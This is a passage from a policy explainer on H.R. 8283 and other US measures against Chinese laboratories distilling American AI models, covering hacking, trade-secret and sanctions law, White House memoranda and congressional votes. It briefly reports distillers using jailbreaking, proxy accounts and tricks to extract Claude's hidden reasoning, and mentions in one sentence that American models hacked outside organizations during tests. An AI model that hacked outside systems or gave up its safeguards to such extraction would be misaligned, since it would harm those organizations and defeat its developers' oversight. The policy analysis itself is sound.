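| Mandatory? | Yes, but with no deadline | The vote is, but a listing isn't | No |
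| Whom it reaches | People and companies that conducted or directed an attack in the past year | Attackers and account sellers identified after the first assessment, plus affiliates the committee adds | Attackers and account sellers from any assessment, if they are entities of concern, plus companies they own at least half of |
| What it stops | Nothing by itself | Supply of specified American goods, software and technology without a licence | Nearly all dealings with Americans, and use of any property within US reach |

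## What can the US government do without the bill, and what has it done?

The US government can already put a company on the Entity List for distilling American models, and it could probably freeze the worst offenders' property under a cyber sanctions order that President Obama signed in 2015. As of 5 December 2026, it does not appear to have used either power against any company for distillation. It has issued warnings, advised American developers on their defences and penalized several Chinese companies for other reasons.

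The ordinary laws against hacking and theft apply less well to distillation. They protect computers, secrets and creative works, but someone distilling a model mostly collects replies that the developer sells to customers.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of such access can also sue. A laboratory that queries Claude with an API key stolen from another company is a clear case of access without authorization.

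The law is much less useful against a customer who opened an account honestly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Georgia police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but his department's rules barred using it for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed their access only when they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them. By that reasoning, a paying customer does not exceed their access by misusing Claude's replies to train a rival model.

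Most of the reported campaigns fall between these two cases, because they relied on false identities and on new accounts that replaced banned ones. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that the company Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Anthropic could make a similar argument against a laboratory that returned after a ban. But the same court said breaking a website's terms was not enough by itself, and the Supreme Court left open whether a limit that appears only in a contract counts. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also directed prosecutors not to bring charges merely for a breach of terms.

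Even a strong case might never reach trial, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*, a client note from the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thieves, or those who profit from the theft, are overseas.

### Are a model's replies trade secrets?

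The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue whoever takes it, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges using the same definition of a trade secret. Under that definition, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.

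A closed model's weights meet both conditions, but a distiller doesn't get the weights. An ordinary reply from the model probably fails the secrecy condition, because the developer sends it to a customer who is generally free to publish it.

The developers' argument is strongest for hidden reasoning, because copying it looks much more like taking a secret than saving a normal answer does. Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning from customers, and according to its September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek used tricks to extract it.

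A developer could also argue that the collection of replies is secret even if each reply is not. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that competitors might have committed misappropriation by using a bot to collect millions of quotes from a software company's insurance database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The comparison with distillation is imperfect, because the company had compiled its database beforehand and kept the whole of it private, while Claude's replies didn't exist until the copier asked for them.

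The copier must also have used improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made). A false identity would therefore help the developer's case. An honest customer would argue that distillation is a kind of reverse engineering, and a court would have to decide whether a contract forbidding it matters.

### Contract and copyright claims

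Breach of contract is easier to prove against a customer who signed up under its real name, since the terms usually forbid training a competing model. But the government isn't a party to the contract, so only the developer can sue. The account holder may be a reseller in another country or a fictitious person. Even if the developer identified the laboratory behind the account and won damages, it would still have to collect them, probably from a company with few American assets.

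Copyright claims would be even weaker. US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so Anthropic probably has no copyright in what Claude writes by itself. OpenAI's business contract gives the customer any rights that exist in the output. The developers might also be reluctant to argue that training on somebody else's text is infringement, because authors and publishers are making that claim against them.

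Copyright law could even weaken the contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by X, the social network, against a company that collected and sold X users' public posts. He reasoned partly that X was using its terms to claim control over the posts that copyright law didn't give it. A developer would reply that its case is stronger than X's because its customers' conversations are private.

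### Sanctions for stealing trade secrets

Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), the government can sanction a foreign company without taking it to court. The President must sanction foreign parties that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country's security or economy. In practice, the government first has to decide that a significant theft took place. The President can also waive the sanctions in the national interest.

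The government didn't use the Act for its first three years. The first case, on 24 February 2026, was against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight secret techniques for exploiting software flaws.

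The October sanctions, imposed under the same Act, targeted five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his own account. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) adds that the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given it seed money for a stake. If the government treated distillation the same way, a laboratory's investors could also face sanctions.

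The Act doesn't require proof that a foreign government was involved. Such proof is hard to get. In Ding's case, the trial judge threw out the economic espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he had acted to benefit the Chinese government, according to Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish news report.

In both cases an employee had taken confidential material from an employer. Distillation involves no such insider, and the developer itself sends out the model's replies. The government would therefore have to conclude, and perhaps convince a court, that those replies contained trade secrets.

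IAPS wants Congress to remove that difficulty by adding a clause to H.R. 8283. Under the clause, any company that Commerce identifies would be treated as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. This would make the Act easier to use, but it could also cover account sellers, who may never have seen a trade secret. It would also reduce the discretion the bill now gives the President, because the Act's sanctions are mandatory unless the President waives them. Just Security defends that discretion, arguing that the power to postpone sanctions gives the President something to bargain with.

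### The cyber sanctions order

Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015, lets the Treasury block the assets of foreigners who carry out harmful cyber activity against the United States. The Treasury used it against the Russian broker on the same day the State Department used PAIPA.

The order fits distillation better than the trade-secret laws do. A January 2025 amendment extended it to the misappropriation of intellectual property and of proprietary or confidential business information, so the government does not have to show that a model's reply is a trade secret. The order also covers unauthorized access to Americans' computers. It applies only to activity that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. The President has already declared the emergency that IEEPA requires.

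The remaining doubt is about the word "misappropriation", because a company that paid for a model's replies would deny having misappropriated anything. But courts usually defer to the Treasury on sanctions, and a laboratory that used stolen keys, false names and tricks to extract hidden reasoning would have a much weaker case against the order than a start-up that had only broken its contract.

### The existing power to list companies

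BIS needs no new law to put a distiller on the Entity List. It can already list a foreign company for acting against American security or foreign policy interests, without proving that the company has done any damage. In November 2026 BIS listed seven companies in Southeast Asia over a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS didn't claim in the rule that any diversion had taken place.

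The obstacle has been political. According to Stan, the committee that approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025 also approved more than 100 other companies, but the administration held back every listing, including DeepSeek's. The public case against DeepSeek was that it had supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, so the committee seems to have approved its listing for reasons other than copying.

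### What H.R. 8283 would add

The bill would therefore give the President little new power to punish. It would require officials to investigate, meet deadlines, vote on some offenders and publish names, all of which are now optional. Just Security notes that the government usually doesn't disclose the evidence behind Entity List additions and IEEPA sanctions. It argues that regular reports and a public list would let Congress see whether the government penalizes the attackers it identifies.

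The bill would also create a legal definition of the conduct, which none of these laws contains. The definition is broader than the hacking law because it covers an honest customer who breaches a ban on training, and it does not depend on whether a model's reply is a trade secret. But it would apply only to the bill's own measures, and the bill would not make extraction a crime or let developers sue over it.

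IAPS also points out that the bill doesn't stop federal agencies from using models made by companies accused under it. IAPS proposes banning access to any model from an entity of concern, with exceptions for national security and research. Because every company in China is an entity of concern, the ban would cover Chinese models whose developers had never copied anything. There may be good security reasons for such a ban, but Congress should not present it as a penalty for distillation.

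### The April memorandum

The White House's main policy statement on distillation is NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026, the day after the House committee approved the bill. Asia Times quotes Kratsios describing campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). He wrote that the campaigns came mainly from China, but Defense One (2026) notes that he named no companies.

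According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he wrote that the copies do not fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on select benchmarks at a lower cost. That claim is easier to defend than the intelligence and security agencies' later statement that distillation is the core of Chinese developers' work. He also warned that foreign companies could use distillation to remove a model's security protections and the mechanisms meant to keep it neutral and truthful.

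The memorandum commits the government to four things:

- telling American AI companies who is copying them and how;
- helping those companies coordinate with each other;
- working with industry on the best ways to detect and stop copying;
- exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

The commitment to help companies coordinate goes further than the bill. Just Security notes that the bill provides for developers to share information with the government but not with each other. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* calls the document a policy memo. Its last commitment is the weakest, because a promise to "explore" measures doesn't oblige anyone to adopt one.

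IAPS found three gaps in the memorandum. The memorandum did not connect distillation with exports of advanced chips, which copiers need in order to use the replies they collect. It did not address the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It also did not specify which legal powers the government would use against offenders or how the government would enforce them. IAPS wants the White House to name those powers publicly, and suggests considering the Entity List and PAIPA.

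Just Security was less troubled by the open wording, again because it leaves room to bargain. It objected that neither the memorandum nor the bill had yet imposed any consequences on the copiers, and it urged the Commerce and Treasury departments to consider using their existing powers without waiting for Congress. It proposed first adding the laboratories to the Entity List, then creating a separate IEEPA sanctions programme for distillation that could later extend to the resellers. It also wanted the antitrust guidance described earlier, so that companies could coordinate as the memorandum intends.

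The two positions are compatible. The White House could name the powers it is prepared to use without promising to use them, and a threat to use them would be more believable if the government had already worked out the legal basis.

### From diplomacy to threats of sanctions

The State Department acted first. On 24 April it sent American diplomats the cable described earlier, and Just Security reports that it also sent Beijing a formal message.

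In June President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). One paragraph gives the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The agencies may share intelligence with the companies, test models' defences with them, help them vet their staff and support security research that companies can't do alone.

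This is more specific than NSTM-4 because it names the officials responsible and sets a deadline, which fell in October. But the partnerships are for defence rather than punishment, and the memorandum isn't addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department controls the Entity List.

Under another paragraph, the Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the Secretary of State must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. This is closer to the bill's proposed assessment, but unlike the bill, it doesn't require a list of offenders or a report to Congress.

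The administration threatened sanctions in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Moonshot published K3's weights five days after the accusation. Once the weights were public, sanctions could still have hurt the company, but they could no longer have stopped other people from getting the model.

### The September advisory

The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published their advisory on 8 September. By naming six companies and describing their methods, it partly fulfilled the promises in NSTM-4 to share information and develop best practices. It made three immediate recommendations to American AI companies, all of them defensive measures discussed earlier.

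The advisory imposed no penalty, and it shows why a prosecution might be difficult. One method the agencies describe is buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. This may well break an AI company's terms of service, but it is very different from hacking. The agencies also describe the use of proxies to get around bans on access from China, which would make a stronger case for prosecution.

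The government could use the published accusation as a basis for further action. If the agencies have evidence against each company, they could submit much of it to the committee that decides on Entity List additions. They may prefer to keep their evidence out of court, though, if it is as uneven as the advisory's list of models.

### Has the government penalized anyone for distillation?

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, despite two months of rumours that it would. The actions that followed were for other reasons.

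The October sanctions over Google's secrets were the harshest. They froze the targets' property, and Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), which reproduces the Treasury's notice, shows that the two venture-capital funds among them also face bans on bank transfers, currency dealing, large loans and American investment. The administration is thus willing to impose severe sanctions over Chinese companies' use of American AI secrets, but it acted here only after a criminal investigation and a conviction, about two and a half years after Ding's arrest. It has no comparable court record for any distillation campaign.

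The seven companies listed in November include a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the accused laboratories, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send the subsidiary anything subject to American export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. The listing doesn't cover Alibaba itself. The stated reason for it was the risk of chip diversion.

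The government has done more about chips. The rule of 19 November on overseas data centres closes much of the gap IAPS identified on rented chips, though it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anything. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

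The same report suggests that the developers' own defences are having an effect. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, and one source partly blamed safeguards against distillation. The source was anonymous and described only one delay, and Zhipu released another model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. If the account is right, Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed a Chinese competitor by making their models harder to copy, although the government has not yet penalized anyone for copying them.

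## How has Congress handled the bill?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 a week after Bill Huizenga introduced it, and nobody voted against it. Huizenga's attempt to attach it to the annual defence policy bill appears to have failed in the House in July 2026. Seven months after its introduction, H.R. 8283 still wasn't law. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

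### From introduction to a committee vote in seven days

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published on 15 April names two Republican sponsors, Huizenga and John Moolenaar. The House referred the bill to the Foreign Affairs Committee, where Huizenga chairs a subcommittee. That week, Moolenaar's select committee on China published a report on how China acquires chips and AI. The report called the extraction of capabilities from American models industrial-scale fraud, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026).

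The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 22 April along with 21 other measures, most of them on export controls. It voted on each separately, so any could go on to the full House without the rest. The committee approved all 22, ten without opposition. The table gives the votes, as listed in the committee's summary of the meeting, on H.R. 8283 and five bills that would affect the same agencies or companies.

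| Bill | What it would do | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Identify and penalize foreign firms that extract the capabilities of closed American models | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8169 | Speed up decisions on proposed changes to the Entity List | 44–0 |
| H.R. 6322 | Reward and protect people who report export violations | 43–1 |
| H.R. 4505 | Station more export-control officers abroad | 41–3 |
| H.R. 8170 | Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment | 36–8 |
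| H.R. 8036 | Let the State, Defense and Energy departments propose export rules to an interagency board | 25–19 |

Some of these bills would make the penalties in H.R. 8283 more effective. Faster Entity List decisions would help the agencies list a laboratory soon after tracing a copying campaign to it, and officers abroad could check where a listed company gets its equipment. The whistleblower bill would help less because it concerns export violations, and copying a model through its replies isn't necessarily one.

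Democrats supported H.R. 8283. On the day of the vote, two other votes split 25 to 19, one on H.R. 8036 and one on an amendment that Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, offered to another bill. Both probably followed party lines, which would mean 19 Democrats were voting that day. Only one of the 44 members who took part in most of the day's votes missed the vote on H.R. 8283, so at least 18 Democrats would have backed it.

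The committee made one change, adopting Huizenga's amendment to transfer the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department. It left the definition of an attack and the choice of penalties as Huizenga had written them.

The unanimous vote after one week is good evidence that members agreed with the bill's aim, but it doesn't show that they had examined the wording. At the meeting, members left unchanged both the Entity List clause, which requires a vote only on attackers identified after the first assessment, and the misprint in the definition of an attack.

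### What members of the two parties said

Huizenga presented the bill mainly as a response to theft. He told WIRX that copying had become "the new frontier of Chinese economic coercion", and linked it to older complaints that Chinese manufacturers got around American patents. Moolenaar put more emphasis on the race between the two countries. In the House Select Committee on China's statement the day after the vote, he said China was stealing because it had fallen behind the United States. He welcomed NSTM-4, the White House's new memorandum on distillation, as complementing Congress's work, and promised to keep working on legislation against distillation.

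Supporters of the package, including the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, emphasized hardware more than copying. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast focused on H.R. 8170, the bill to restrict chipmaking equipment, and called China's access to such machines "one of the gravest issues we face today". Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that members of both parties wanted to close loopholes that gave China access to Nvidia chips and other American technology.

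Bloomberg Law expected objections to the package from the White House and from industry, which had already raised concerns about new limits on chipmaking tools. H.R. 8283 was easier to support because it wouldn't directly stop American companies from selling chips or machines to ordinary Chinese customers, and it would let the President decide whether to impose blocking sanctions. American AI developers, the companies with the most to say about copying, are also the victims of it.

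Two senior Democrats on the committee were also working with Huizenga on enforcement. The committee approved H.R. 4505, a bill to send more officers abroad, according to *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office. The bill was introduced by Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on Huizenga's subcommittee. Huizenga and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the full committee, helped lead it.

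In October George Whitesides of California, a Democrat and one of the two sponsors of the AI Cyber Defense Act, made a different argument for acting against distillation. He told Johnson that every month in which the United States stopped adversaries from stealing its progress was a month gained for building safeguards. Hansen makes the same case for H.R. 8283, which she says would allow more time to develop American models safely. She begins with incidents in which American companies' models hacked outside organizations during tests.

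This argument depends on what American developers do with the extra time. H.R. 8283 would slow their foreign competitors but wouldn't require American developers to use any of their lead to work on safety. Even their cooperation with Commerce's assessment would be voluntary.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

A bill that a committee approves may still not reach the House floor. Its supporters can instead try to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members file their proposed NDAA amendments with the House Rules Committee, which the majority party controls. The committee decides which amendments the House may consider.

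Amendments to the 2027 bill were due by 5 p.m. on 18 June, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). Huizenga's amendment, dated 16 June, would have added all of H.R. 8283 to the end of that bill as a separate division. He made few changes to the version the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved. IAPS had suggested several changes that spring, but the U.S. House of Representatives' copy of the June amendment leaves out its proposals on longer reporting, antitrust law and sharing developers' reports between agencies.

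In July the House Rules Committee proposed a rule for the defence bill under which members could offer only the amendments on its list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor debate, describes all 320 except No. 43. None of those described would add the model-theft bill. Huizenga is named as the sponsor of one, No. 166, which would ease the transfer of missile-related technology to Australia and Britain, and Moolenaar of three, on construction in the Pacific, monitoring equipment on rail cars and unmanned ground vehicles. Unless No. 43 contained the model-theft bill, the House never voted on adding it to the defence bill.

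Three of the amendments that the House did adopt, all by voice vote as parts of larger groups, come fairly close to the subject:

- No. 153, from Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the Pentagon's AI office give priority to tracking China's AI capabilities and prepare to counter hostile AI.
- No. 161 would have the Pentagon examine whether existing security standards protect AI data centres from foreign spies.
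- No. 168 would have it write voluntary guidance to help AI contractors guard against espionage and disloyal staff.

The second and third could help protect a model's weights, but they would do nothing to stop a laboratory from collecting a model's replies through a reseller's accounts.

The absence of Huizenga's text from the guide is weak evidence that anyone opposed it. The Rules Committee gave one late proposal the number 1,319, so members filed at least four times as many amendments as the House could consider. The guide also omits a proposal to require licences for exports of certain computer chips. Its 37 named sponsors included Huizenga, Moolenaar, Kamlager-Dove, Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Mast and the committee's senior Democrat, Meeks. Since a proposal with that support wasn't considered, Huizenga's failure probably had little to do with the details of H.R. 8283.

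Republican leaders may have left the proposals out to keep disputes over export controls out of the defence bill. According to the Bloomberg Law report, the administration had held back from significant new curbs on technology for China, and the leaders may not have wanted to force a decision on them. They probably didn't exclude the proposals merely because they weren't about defence, since the House accepted an amendment to keep selling a postage stamp that raises money for breast cancer research.

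The timing was also unlucky for Huizenga. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. The next day, the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the defence bill had passed, and International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026) reported that lawmakers were targeting Chinese models they believed were developed with stolen American technology. By then it was probably too late to add another amendment to the bill.

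The House's version of the defense authorization bill isn't final, because the two chambers have to agree on a single text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, mid-October 2026) compares it with the version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved. In several recent years, senior members have negotiated the final text informally and brought it to both chambers as a new bill, which lets them include provisions that neither version had. They could add H.R. 8283 in this way, and the unanimous committee vote would help persuade them that it was uncontroversial. But they could also leave it out without a public vote or an explanation.

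### Related bills in the Senate and the House

The China AI Power Report Act, the August bill from Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, overlaps with H.R. 8283 but isn't a Senate version of it. Its assessment could produce some of the same findings as Commerce's, but would cover China's AI capabilities much more broadly. Reports under H.R. 8283 would go to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls and would probably handle the bill if it reached the Senate.

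The AI Cyber Defense Act, the October bill from Harrigan and Whitesides, takes a milder approach to the same conduct. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary guidance against distillation attacks and run a round table of governments and AI companies. The round table would develop voluntary standards for using AI to defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Harrigan told Johnson that he also wants independent security experts to take part, so that an organization could adopt a ready-made set of best practices.

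Harrigan supports the bill on economic grounds. He says American companies have a lead of six to twelve months that is "incredibly expensive" to maintain. He thinks China has chosen to stay that far behind and copy American models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. He fears that if the American AI market then falters, China could use the money it saved to overtake the United States.

He is right that copying lets a follower save money, but a lag of six to twelve months doesn't show that China chose to be behind. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips, so they would probably lag even if they wanted to spend as much as their rivals. Staying behind may also be a bigger disadvantage than it used to be. IAPS reports that the British government thinks the capabilities of the best models now double every four months, up from every eight, and that leading Chinese open-weight models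 are about eight months behind. On those figures, an eight-month lag now amounts to two doublings instead of one.

The October bill would be easier to pass than H.R. 8283, since it would not penalize anyone or require officials to accuse a company by name. It would also achieve less, because the NSA, CISA and FBI have already published advice on detecting distillation, and American developers have their own reasons to follow such advice. NIST's most useful contribution might be to define a distillation attack more carefully than H.R. 8283 defines a model extraction attack.

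But if Congress passed both bills as written, their definitions might differ. NIST is part of Commerce, so one office in the department could tell developers that breaching a contract without deception was not an attack, while another office put a company on the Attackers List for doing so. Congress could avoid this by using the same definition in both bills, or by having Commerce apply the one NIST developed.

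### What could happen before 3 January

From 5 December, Congress has 29 days, including Christmas, to pass the bill. Attaching it to the final defence bill is probably the most realistic route, because Congress will want to finish that bill anyway.

Passing H.R. 8283 on its own would require agreement from many more people. The House has a quick procedure for uncontroversial bills, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 members if all 435 vote. H.R. 8283 could plausibly reach that number, since nobody opposed it in committee. The Senate can also pass a bill quickly, but only if no senator objects. A single senator worried about the breadth of the definition or about retaliation from Beijing could force supporters to find 60 votes and several days of floor time, which Senate leaders rarely have to spare in December.

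A late vote would also let President Trump stop the bill by doing nothing. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it to Congress. If Congress adjourns for good before those days run out, an unsigned bill dies and Congress cannot override the decision. This could happen if the bill reached him after 22 December, because this Congress would end before the ten days were over.

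Supporters gained a new argument on 20 November, when Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published their joint report. It concludes that much of China's progress in AI rests on extraction from American models. If that is right, another year without a law could be harmful. The report's conclusion goes beyond the public evidence, but members of Congress who have seen the classified annex may find it more convincing.

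### Under Democratic majorities

If the bill lapses, someone will have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committee's vote will no longer count. The new Foreign Affairs Committee could approve the same text within weeks, but it would not have to consider it.

Republicans will lose the chairmanships that helped advance the bill in April. Meeks is the obvious candidate to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee. His record suggests he would be open to a similar bill, since he worked with Huizenga on H.R. 4505 and put his name to the chip amendment in June. The select committee on China has a less certain future because the House has to renew it in each new Congress. If Democrats didn't renew it, Moolenaar's investigations of distillation would have to move to another committee.

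Democrats may also want a different bill. Many could support H.R. 8283 for Whitesides's reason, to gain time for safeguards, and might then ask American developers for something in return. For example, Congress could require a developer that used Commerce's reporting channel to let independent experts check how it traced a campaign. That would also reduce some doubts about relying on accusations from the copied companies. But each new obligation on American companies would give Republicans and the industry a reason to oppose a bill that has had almost no open opponents in Congress so far.

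Democrats will need Republican votes in any case. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump will still be in office, where he could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The safest course for a Democratic sponsor would be to keep the bill close to the version both parties approved and use the delay to fix it.

Some of the changes would be trivial, such as updating the year in the title. The sponsors might also want to update the bill's reference to the government's list of countries under arms embargoes, which uses the list as it stood on 1 January 2026. The most useful change would be to the Entity List clause. If the President signed the bill as written on 1 July 2027, the agencies would have until 27 January 2028 to vote, but they would not have to consider the companies behind the 2026 campaigns unless Commerce had caught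 them copying again.

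## Would the penalties deter copying, and what might they cost?

The penalties in H.R. 8283 could probably deter a Chinese company that has foreign customers and investors, if the company believed the President would use them. They would do much less to deter a laboratory that has neither. Chinese companies have had little reason so far to believe that he would, because the Trump administration threatened sanctions over distillation in July 2026 and, as of 5 December, did not appear to have imposed any.

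Supporters of the bill think copying continues because copiers go unpunished. FDD Action endorsed the bill, saying its penalties would make attacks "cost more than they yield". In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) argues that the government "must go on offense to counter and deter this campaign". Mahmood wrote the paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* makes the argument most fully, describing copiers as facing "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost".

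The penalties would deter copying only if the government can identify the copiers and the copiers depend on something the United States can withhold. The copiers must also believe that the United States would withhold it, and value it more than what they gain by copying.

### The calculation a laboratory faces

Suppose a laboratory gains G from copying and would lose L if the United States penalized it. Let p be the chance of a penalty if it copies, and q the chance of a penalty if it doesn't. The threat deters a laboratory that thinks only about money when

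(p − q) × L > G

The formula includes q because a company that expects to be punished anyway gains nothing by not copying. If copying is worth $20 million, p is 30 per cent and q is 5 per cent, the loss has to exceed $80 million to deter it. If q rises to 20 per cent, perhaps because the government often accuses the wrong company, the loss has to exceed $200 million. With q back at 5 per cent but p at 6 per cent, it has to exceed $2 billion.

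Published estimates put the savings from copying in the millions of dollars, although giving a model a new skill sooner could be worth much more than the copied text. A large company such as Alibaba could easily lose more than these estimated savings under blocking sanctions. The supporters' argument is therefore more likely to be weak on whether a company would be penalized than on whether the penalty would be large enough.

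By the same formula, restrictions on every Chinese company don't discourage copying. The November rule on overseas data centres applies whether or not a company has copied anything. According to The Business Times, it could delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later, which is good evidence that Zhipu depends on computing power abroad. But once Zhipu has lost that computing power, Washington can no longer threaten to take it away, and copying becomes more attractive because it saves scarce chips.

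### Can the government identify the copiers?

Anthropic has traced campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. But a watermark doesn't show how the developer got the marked text.

Most of the public evidence still comes from the copied companies. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions, thinks this raises due process questions. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, or a similar independent body to learn to verify attacks itself. Independent verification would be fairer and would also strengthen the deterrent by lowering q.

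Efforts to identify Russian copiers have been less successful. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that OpenAI had reported distillation attacks from Russia, but no Russian company has been named in the accusations made public since. The threat of penalties does little to deter Russian copiers if nobody can identify them.

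Penalties would also give copiers a reason to hide better. Fedasiuk expects a determined laboratory to work through resellers or data-labelling firms in other countries. He still favours sanctions because those channels are slower, cost more and carry less data. Slowing and limiting copying is a more realistic aim than stopping it.

### What could the offenders lose?

Fedasiuk writes that American penalties could cut a laboratory off from American cloud computing, American capital or Western business customers, depending on the penalty. IAPS adds that putting a company on the Entity List warns cloud providers and chip distributors that dealing with it is risky, so some may stop even where the law lets them continue.

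Companies that sell abroad have the most to lose. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it runs an international shopping site. MiniMax earned most of its revenue outside China before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Either could lose customers as soon as the US announced sanctions, because banks in other countries usually won't risk their access to dollars for one client.

A laboratory that works only for Chinese state bodies, using Chinese money and chips, has no such customers to lose. Freezing its American property would do nothing if it owned none. DeepSeek was close to this position in its early years, when its owner, High-Flyer, paid for its research, although it has always had users abroad. Sanctions on individuals might still have some effect, because an engineer may later want to travel, study or work abroad.

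Exporters could also try to avoid sanctions by having a separate company with no foreign business collect Claude's replies and pass them on as training data. The bill covers anyone who "directed" an attack, but investigators would have to prove the connection between the two companies.

Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that American penalties can strengthen the incentive to copy. Chinese cities pay part of AI companies' computing bills, and more if the companies use Chinese chips. One Beijing development zone refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on others. When Washington restricts foreign chips, companies depend more on the subsidized ones, and therefore on the state. To meet the standards for more state support, they then seek new capabilities wherever they can find them, including from American models.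 Washington responds with tighter controls, which restart the cycle.

This argument works better against general chip controls than against penalties for copying. Losing foreign customers for copying Claude gives a company a reason to stop, which a general chip shortage does not. Sun accepts that enforcement raises costs and makes other companies hesitate, but expects it to redirect the demand for new capabilities rather than remove it. But if the companies turned to their own research or to models they could lawfully use, the bill would have achieved its purpose.

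Sun's example of Manus, an AI company founded in China, is more worrying for supporters of the bill. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, took American investment and built its product on models such as Claude. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, but in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to call off the deal. If Beijing keeps its AI companies from forming such ties, they will have less to lose from US sanctions.

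A government can also protect its companies from sanctions. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema compared Russian companies that Western governments sanctioned after 2014 with similar unsanctioned companies. The sanctioned companies lost revenue, assets and staff relative to the unsanctioned ones, but those the Russian state considered strategic did better than other sanctioned companies, apparently because the state shielded them. The Chinese government would probably consider its best AI laboratories strategic too.

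### What earlier penalties achieved

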